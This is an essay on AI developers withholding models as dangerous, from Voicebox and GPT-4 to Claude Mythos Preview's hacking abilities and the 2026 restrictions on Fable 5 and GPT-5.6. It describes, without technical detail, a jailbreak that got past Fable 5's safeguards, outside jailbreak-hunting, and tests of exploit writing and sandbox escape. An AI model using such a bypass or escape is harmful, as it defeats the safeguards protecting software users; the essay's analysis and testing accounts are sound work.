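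Voicebox is better evidence of a sincere danger claim than GPT-3, because withholding it was a departure from Meta's usual practice. The Stack contrasted the decision with Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open AI. In February 2023 Meta had released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers under a non-commercial licence, and the weights leaked online within about a week. Despite the leak, Meta published Llama 2 for commercial use in July, a month after withholding Voicebox. If Meta had wanted an excuse for secrecy, it would more likely have used it for its language models, which had the larger market. But Gizmodo suggested that Meta might be saving a lucrative model for later, and Meta's statement could not rule this out. In late 2023 Meta let people try Audiobox, a successor to Voicebox, on a website.

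Microsoft had already withheld its voice-copying program VALL-E because of possible misuse, SiliconANGLE reported. In June 2024 its researchers described VALL-E 2, which they said matched human speech on standard tests. They called it purely a research project, said there were no plans to make it a product or open it to the public, and warned that people might use it to impersonate a particular speaker or fool a system that identifies callers by voice. Their tests measured speech quality, not how often such fraud would succeed.

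OpenAI was more specific about Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. It had built the model in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its own products. In March 2024 it announced that a few partners were also using it to copy voices, with the speakers' consent, but that it would not yet offer voice copying widely because of the risk of misuse. It recommended that banks stop using voices to identify customers. A year later OpenAI still had not made voice copying generally available. It was therefore selling one use of the model while withholding another, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

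The public could already clone voices when the three companies withheld their models. ElevenLabs, a start-up, had opened its cloning service in January 2023, and within days people were using it to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. This misuse makes the stated danger credible, but the added harm from Voicebox, VALL-E 2 or Voice Engine depended on how much better they were than what fraudsters could already buy. The companies did not publish an estimate of that.

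### Safety and competition in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023 but withheld details of how it had made the model. The 98-page technical report left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

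Schmidt (2023) was among the first to circulate that passage, in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*. He argued that training data determines much of what a model produces, so people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where not to use it. He also doubted that OpenAI had given all its reasons. Stability AI was facing lawsuits over the images in its training data, and a company that hides its data is harder to sue.

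One test of whether safety was a cover is whether OpenAI would have hidden how GPT-4 worked anyway. Competition alone would have been enough reason, since Google and others were trying to catch up. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in an interview that week that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that he expected safety to become more important later. If he was right, safety probably made no difference to the decision.

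The report also gave the same two reasons, competition and safety, for every omission. Safety is a plausible reason to withhold the training method, which could help a careless rival build an equally capable model. It is a less plausible reason to withhold the list of data sources, and it hardly explains withholding the number of parameters. If OpenAI had given a reason for each item, readers could have judged them separately. OpenAI did promise to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure.

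OpenAI (2024) explained its position a year later, in a comment to an American government agency that was studying open-weight models. It said it could keep finding and reducing risks after releasing a hosted model. Working with Microsoft, it had recently cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. With the weights, those hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. The company also pointed out that it had published the weights of other models, including Whisper, which turns speech into text.

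This is a good argument for keeping the weights private, but not for withholding the technical details. OpenAI can close a hacker's account whether or not the hacker knows how many parameters the model has. The comment also weakened the case that GPT-4 itself was dangerous, because it said that OpenAI's most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". An OpenAI study had concluded that GPT-4 posed no significant added risk of helping people create biological threats.

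OpenAI could reply that in 2023 it was thinking of the models others would build with its methods. The word "cover" also doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI openly gave competition as a reason and listed it first. A company trying to disguise a commercial decision would have mentioned only safety. But critics of GPT-2 had worried that developers would use danger as a respectable reason for secrecy. Here OpenAI cited danger, without evidence that anyone could check, to support a decision it had strong commercial reasons to make anyway.

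### The cases compared

The last column of the table shows how long the same developer or a rival took to release something comparable. GPT-4 is missing because OpenAI released the model itself.

| Model withheld | Harm named | Evidence of harm offered | Comparable release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest Grover, 2019 | Fake news | Readers' ratings, detection tests | Same team, several months |
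| Meena, 2020 | Unsafe or biased replies | None | BlenderBot, 3 months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Spam, harassment, deception | Readers' failure to spot its articles, tests for bias | OPT-175B, 23 months |
| Imagen, 2022 | Harassment, misinformation, stereotypes | Outside audit of some training data, small internal tests | Stable Diffusion, 3 months |
| Parti, 2022 | Fake images, stereotypes | Mostly earlier research | Stable Diffusion, 2 months |
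| Voicebox, 2023 | Unspecified misuse | None in its statement | Voice cloning already on sale |
| VALL-E 2, 2024 | Impersonation, fooling voice checks | Tests of speech quality only | Voice cloning already on sale |
| Voice Engine, 2024 | Impersonation, fooling voice checks | Trials with partners, no figures on fraud | Voice cloning already on sale |

"Comparable" is a loose term because nobody outside the companies could run most of these models next to their rivals. But the public got something similar within a few months in every case except GPT-3, which was by far the most expensive of these models for a rival to rebuild. The claims were hardest to check by building a rival model where withholding delayed public access to a similar model the longest, as one would expect from the precedent argument.

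The table also shows that Google withheld Imagen and Parti as dangerous, as Meta did with Voicebox and Microsoft with VALL-E 2. These cases disprove a statement that became common in the press in 2026, that no major developer had done this between GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview. It is easier to defend the narrower statement that, in these cases, no company kept its best general-purpose language model from paying customers because of what criminals might do with it. Google's stated worry about Meena was the chatbot's own replies, and OpenAI sold access to GPT-3.

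### How far the claim spread

Five of the eight decisions in the table involved fairly clear danger claims: Imagen, Parti, Voicebox, VALL-E 2 and Voice Engine. The claims for Meena and GPT-3 were partial, and Grover's developers mostly denied that their model was dangerous. Other developers therefore did make such claims, as stated in premise 3. But of the developers in the table, only Grover's team and OpenAI publicly connected their decisions with GPT-2. Companies had also known about Tay since 2016 and had legal and reputational risks to consider, so some of them might have withheld these models even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 on the first day.

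The claim did not become routine either. Google published the weights of T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2. Meta released language models both before and after it withheld Voicebox. If developers had come to use danger as an excuse to withhold any model, they would not have withheld some and released others.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's prediction was more accurate than Hugh Zhang's. The foundation had expected large corporate laboratories to withhold work on their own authority, and all five clear claims came from large companies that did so. Zhang had expected others to lie, but nobody has shown that any of these claims was false, and the companies did little to exploit them for publicity. Google, for example, put its reasons near the end of long technical papers. An obscure start-up could have made a false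 claim that nobody noticed or recorded, but such a claim would have done little of the damage that critics feared.

Many of the claims had little support, however. Google gave no safety results for Meena, and Meta did not say what it feared people would do with Voicebox. Rivals' releases of similar models provide a rough check on the claims. Chatbots did insult people, and criminals and trolls did misuse image generators and cloned voices, so the companies had identified real harms. This does not show that the harms were large enough to justify withholding the models, and the companies that released similar ones evidently thought they were not.

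By 2025 the leading companies usually released their models with safeguards. OpenAI said in a 2024 comment that its policy was not to offer any model it rated high risk unless safeguards brought the risk down to medium. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against helping people make biological or chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model was capable enough to need them. That August OpenAI published the weights of two language models. It had first trained the larger one to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell below the company's threshold for high risk.

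A standard checklist for academic conference authors set a similar rule. It asked them to release models with a high risk of misuse only with "necessary safeguards", such as usage guidelines or filters. *ARGenSeg* (2025), which describes a model that picks out objects in pictures, answered "No" when asked whether it described any safeguards. It said that there were none yet, but that guidelines would be in place when the model was released.

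## Claude Mythos Preview and whether outsiders could check the danger

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not release it to the public. The usual practice with a risky model was to add safeguards and then release it. Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take control of it. Premise 1 of the precedent argument is that outsiders cannot check a danger claim about a model they cannot examine. Mythos Preview is the best-documented case for testing this premise, because Anthropic published far more evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 and let several outside groups test the model.

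### The announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". The company's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks published the same day, explains that Anthropic made this decision because the skills that made the model useful to defenders "could, if broadly available, also accelerate offensive exploitation".

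The public therefore got neither the weights nor a hosted service. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block suspicious ones, because defenders also need to write exploits.

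The company planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model and eventually to let everyone use models as capable as Mythos Preview, though it set no date for that wider release. It promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed, much as a developer would under provisional acceptance.

According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous models. The company had reviewed the model under that policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold for checking the decision to withhold the model.

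### Tests that only Anthropic could run

The most quoted figure comes from a test on the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, had found ways to crash Firefox 147, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since fixed. Anthropic sorted these crashes into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five attempts to turn each group into an exploit that ran its own code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced 181 working exploits in those 250 attempts and got partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

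The test was easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic used only the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, without the sandbox that normally isolates it from the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and overall it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The 181 successes therefore show that the model could reliably exploit a few flaws, not 181 different ones. FeedBagel's headline, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits*, gave the correct percentage but mentioned a sandbox that the test had left out.

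Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. CyberGym is a public set of 1,507 known flaws that a model must trigger after reading a short description. Anyone could download the tasks, but only people with access to Mythos Preview could repeat its run. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, used 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in a later Anthropic system card. That would cut the gap from about 17 percentage points to 9, if the Mythos Preview score needed no similar correction. Epoch AI also suspected that CyberGym had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models.

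### Repairs that anyone could look up

When programmers repair software flaws, they leave a public record. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" and described a few that their owners had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

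Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, checked this on the day of the announcement. He found a repair dated 25 March in OpenBSD's public records and saw that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He needed neither the model nor Anthropic's help. The records showed that the flaw was real and old, but not that the model had found it on its own.

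For many flaws that were still open to attack, Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash* of its description of the flaw. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a document, and in practice nobody can write a different document that gives the same string. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that the company already had that description in April. This partly solves a problem with provisional acceptance, because a developer that calls its evidence too dangerous to publish can still commit to it immediately and reveal it once programmers have repaired the flaw. But a hash does not show how serious the flaw is or how much help the model had.

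Mozilla provided the strongest confirmation from a software maker. The well-known security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quoted Mozilla's statement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview, and called this "an extraordinary number". Mozilla had earlier fixed 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 found in two weeks, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*. But these totals do not show how much time and computing each search took. A personal blog post, *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs*, notes that Mozilla considered its own custom tools central to the results, and that some of the flaws would not have been enough for an attack on their own. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*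 reported that Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws.

Other partners' results were harder to check because most of the flaws they found were still secret. On 22 May, Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. The partners knew their own software best, but they had received free use of the model.

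Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published an error rate. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them severe. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of the flaws rated severe. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and severe, so the model had rated the severity of more than a quarter of them too high.

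### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated takeover of a company network, a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each model had the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, though Mythos Preview cost more per token.

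AISI first tested an older version of the model. In May it published results for a newer version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows how many of ten attempts completed each simulated attack.

| Model | 32-step company network | Second network, with industrial equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, older version | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |

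The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic had described similar limits in its system card, including a report from unnamed outside testers that the model had found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

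AISI's first results understated the danger because they came from an older version of Mythos Preview, and the newer version did much better. Testers can judge only the version the developer gives them. Having two versions also confused the public debate, according to Epoch AI, because people who said GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview were often citing scores for the older one. Anthropic's partners had the newer version.

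Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. It estimated that the newer version was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 3 and 13 months. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 months, with a range of 1 to 5. The ranges overlap, so the size of the newer version's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, and AISI built the fourth.

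### What the sceptics found

The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. Anthropic had offered the model to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, signed a contract to use it but never got access. After weeks of delay, someone with access scanned curl for him and sent a report. He described the result on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

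The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws in 178,000 lines of code. After a few hours' work, curl's security team agreed that one was a security flaw and rated it low in severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more security flaws. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools and concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". He added that he could speak for only one project, and that the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs.

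Curl had more flaws than the short list included. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE and other organisations soon found 18 more, including one that was 25 years old. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg announced another batch for October, including one rated high in severity. By November the project had confirmed 81 that year, according to *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (daniel.haxx.se). Some may be in newer code, but the 25-year-old flaw was there when Mythos Preview scanned curl. This counts against the idea that the model could find almost anything, although one scan cannot show what repeated scans would have found.

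AISLE had also tested whether other models could find the flaws that Anthropic had presented. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small, cheap models the faulty code from FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight found the flaw, which Mythos Preview had discovered and exploited. Only one of the eight fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw. AISLE sells a competing service, but it published the models' full answers. Its products had also found more than 180 confirmed flaws since mid-2025, using several companies' models. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Fort says that this mixture worked at a fraction of the cost of relying on the most advanced models.

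Spending also complicated Anthropic's case. Epoch AI counted severe flaws recorded by 21 organisations, and the count exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. A better model could explain the rise, but so could $100 million in free usage and the effort that went with it. To separate the two, a tester would have to give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same code, tools and budget, then count the real flaws each found. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark hard enough for this comparison.

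By June, Schneier had also turned critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models did. He thought there was "something fishy" about Anthropic's figures and objected that the company withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Chris Drake replied in a comment that without those details, Schneier couldn't know that the claim about Mythos Preview was false either.

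### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Most of this criticism concerns how well the model finds flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's staff were more worried about its exploits, and most of all about its ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. The sceptics had reason to focus on finding flaws, because the April announcement had given great prominence to the thousands found. But they mostly conceded that the model was ahead on exploits. Fort called Anthropic's examples "genuinely sophisticated", and none of his small models reproduced a key step in the FreeBSD exploit. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* says that AISLE's report and another critical one both left open whether Mythos Preview was better at building exploits.

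The AISLE experiment also did not make the models search a whole program for flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models got detailed context, including which part of the code to examine. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw. A model that reports a flaw in every function will find all ten, but it will also raise 9,990 false alarms that somebody has to check. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE tested six models for false alarms by giving each one the repaired FreeBSD code three times. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one never did. Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. In a later exchange about the essay, he argued that people should judge AISLE by its discoveries in real software, which he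 said matched or surpassed those of Mythos Preview.

Other critics credited the tools around the model. The flyingpenguin blog post *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos* argues that the real threat is the software people build to direct a model, and that nothing has shown the model itself to be new. Such software may explain part of Mozilla's total, but it does not explain AISI's results, where Mythos Preview got further than other models on the same network with the same token limit.

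On the first day, Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but that he expected the caution to be warranted in this case. He based this on the OpenBSD repair and on accounts from people with no stake in Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had said that AI-written security reports had suddenly changed from nonsense to real findings about a month earlier. Stenberg, who later dismissed the hype, was spending hours a day on such reports.

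That evidence supports the general warning about AI and hacking better than it supports the decision to withhold this model. The reports that Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg described reached them before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and earlier models could already produce good reports. In June, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits and made fewer false alarms, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Epoch AI still thought that general release would probably have forced companies to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

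### What the head start achieved

The restriction was supposed to give defenders time to repair their software. Mozilla used that time to make 271 repairs, which protect everyone who installs the update. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. By 22 May Anthropic had told them about an estimated 530 severe flaws, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

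Anthropic gave reasons to expect more repairs. Security researchers usually allow 90 days before they publish a flaw, and most of that time remained. A severe flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also admitted adding to the load on "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Having enough people to make repairs mattered at least as much as having the strongest model. Anthropic said that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

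Unauthorised users may also have reached Mythos Preview through an outside contractor, according to headlines carried by FeedBagel, which collects news stories. The headlines do not establish what those users did with it. The restriction depended on letting in only trustworthy people, and Anthropic had decided not to block suspicious requests, so any intruder would have benefited from that decision. But Anthropic kept the weights, so it could still cut off an account.

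On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.5 was already close. In AISI's May results, it matched the older version of Mythos Preview on the company network but trailed the version that partners were using. GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a wave of disastrous attacks, and some sceptics took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits and attackers need time to adopt a new tool.

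Defenders thus had a lead of some weeks before the public could use a roughly comparable model, and a longer one before it could use anything as good as the newer version. Anthropic itself shortened the wait in June by releasing Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented, because nobody knows what criminals would have done with the model in April. The clearest benefit is that programmers fixed flaws before attackers had a similar tool, but the May update gives no total for repairs in the partners' own software.

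### Did GPT-2 make people doubt the warning?

According to premise 4, false claims make people less likely to believe true warnings. GPT-2 is not a clear example, since OpenAI had said only that it was unsure, but many people remembered it as a false claim. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* opened with OpenAI declaring GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" and the industry rolling its eyes, which attributes the newspapers' phrase to the company. If a remembered false alarm still makes people doubt warnings years later, some of that doubt should have been visible in April 2026.

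Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports heated debate over whether Anthropic was "just building hype". But the prominent sceptics gave reasons unrelated to GPT-2. Stenberg cited his scan and Fort cited his experiments. Schneier objected to missing data and to journalists who repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, and he thought the public believed the warning too readily.

Most writers who brought up GPT-2 used it to explain why Mythos Preview was different. The Decoder contrasted a model that wrote passable text with one that had found real flaws in widely used software. In *Claude Mythos*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-2 harmless but OpenAI's caution reasonable at the time, because nobody knew what such text would do. He thought Mythos Preview posed a specific danger, since it would give attackers ways into nearly all software.

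The organisations that could act did not dismiss the warning either. Large companies joined the project at once, AISI tested the model, and in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They could examine the model or its results themselves, so they had little need to rely on their memory of GPT-2. This fits the invented example for premise 4, in which an outside check restored much of the belief that false claims had destroyed.

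This evidence concerns experts, journalists and companies, and reveals little about ordinary readers or about small businesses that ignored the news and never explained why. To measure how the GPT-2 episode affected them, a researcher would have had to compare people who remembered it with similar people who did not. The evidence shows only that remembering GPT-2 did not stop people who could check the claim from responding seriously.

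### Which assertions could outsiders confirm?

A danger claim contains five assertions, and outsiders could check some much better than others. They largely confirmed that the model could do what Anthropic said it could. AISI watched it carry out simulated attacks, Mozilla fixed the flaws the model found, and outside firms measured its false alarms. The figure of 181 Firefox exploits came only from Anthropic, although other tests were broadly consistent with it.

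Even without evidence from Anthropic, it was plausible that criminals would use such an ability. Cybercrime is an established business, and Axios reports that at least one in five incidents in 2025 hit companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Some of these companies have networks like the poorly defended one that AISI simulated. But outsiders could not measure how much more harm criminals would do with this model.

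Outsiders reached mixed conclusions about whether Claude Mythos Preview was more dangerous than existing tools. They found good evidence that it was better at writing exploits, but disagreed about whether it was better at finding flaws. They could also confirm, by testing rival models, that withholding it gave defenders some time. They had to rely on Anthropic and its partners for most of the information about what defenders had done with that time.

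Outsiders had to rely almost entirely on Anthropic's word that the harm avoided by restricting Mythos Preview outweighed the benefits lost. It was a general-purpose model, so the restriction also kept it from people who wanted it for other work, such as programming. It solved 93.9% of the tasks on a standard programming test, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Even among defenders, Anthropic had offered access to about 200 organisations by June, though it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need tools of this kind. Anthropic did not estimate what people without access lost by waiting, either in the announcement or in the two updates.

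Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it fails here partly because this danger was unusually easy to check. Programmers can confirm a flaw by examining their own code, and they leave a public record when they fix it. A model that was dangerous because it could manipulate people would leave no such record. Even in this case, AISI could test the model only because Anthropic let it, and Stenberg never got to use it himself, although he had a signed contract.

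## Restricted models after Mythos: who profits and who decides

Premise 2 of the precedent argument is that developers profit from claiming a model is dangerous. GPT-2 was a poor test of this because OpenAI had no product on sale in February 2019. By 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had paying customers, and both restricted models they could have sold to anyone. In June the US government began restricting models as well, so developers no longer decided alone who could use them.

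### OpenAI's models for approved users

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests. GPT-5.4 itself was already on general sale. OpenAI offered the new version first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It was also expanding a broader programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who could use the ordinary models with fewer refusals after proving their identity.

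GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the levels of access with a request for a program that exploits a published software flaw. The public GPT-5.5 refuses. For a verified defender, the same model writes the program but will not try it on a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the program and tries it. OpenAI said it had not meant to make this model much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, only more willing to help. The danger it claimed therefore came from the model having fewer safeguards, since the public could already use an equally skilled model that refused such requests. A company looking for headlines would have had little reason to explain such a modest claim so plainly.

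The restriction on GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, is harder to assess. OpenAI announced the model on 16 April for approved business customers in the United States, who had to do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved staff. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives biological misuse as the reason for the restriction but reports no test of how much the model would help users cause harm. The results it reports are about useful work. On one public benchmark, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six of 11 research tasks.

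A TIME article of 24 April, reprinted by Jaano Junction as *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, said it was unclear why OpenAI had restricted GPT-Rosalind in particular. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told TIME that a hacking threat is easy to measure because testers can see whether a model breaks into existing systems. Biological research has many stages and takes longer, so it is less clear whether releasing a biology model would lead to harm. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

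### Fable 5 and the export-control order

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to Project Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic answered that it had since built better safeguards. It had invited outsiders to look for a universal *jailbreak*, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first test.

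Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the written order did not explain the security concern in any detail, and officials had provided only spoken evidence.

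The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to public accounts summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown, the method unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also says that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

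In this case, the government made the danger claim and the developer asked for evidence. The precedent argument applies to officials too, because accepting one unexplained order makes the next one easier to issue. Anthropic's rebuttal also relied on its own tests, although anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them on the public models.

The order also relied on an unusually broad reading of export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

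On 26 June the department let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic wrote that the department's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Their finding is awkward for the officials who issued the order, though strong safeguards can still have a gap.

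### The customers of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June and started with around 20 organisations, which it did not name publicly. In practice, OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers and officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

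OpenAI made only a weak danger claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. The model found flaws and parts of exploits in tests on two web browsers, but did not build a complete working attack without help. OpenAI placed it below "Critical", the top level of risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that tests cannot cover every possible misuse, and gives this as one reason for a phased release. But it says OpenAI limited the release to a small group of partners because the government asked it to, and objects to such a process becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI had written in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but ten weeks later officials were commenting on its customer list.

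After CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that President Trump's executive order of 2 June bars compulsory licensing of AI models.

The official was right about the formal position, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced its main rival's best models off the market, so it could hardly treat the request as an ordinary suggestion. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told reporters that since Mythos the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

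| Restricted model, 2026 | Who could use it at first | Who wanted the restriction | What the public could use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-Rosalind, April | Approved US businesses | OpenAI | OpenAI's general models |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |
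| Mythos 5, June | Glasswing partners | Anthropic, then also the US government | Fable 5, except from 12 to 30 June |
| GPT-5.6, June | About 20 approved organisations | The US government | GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 from 9 July |
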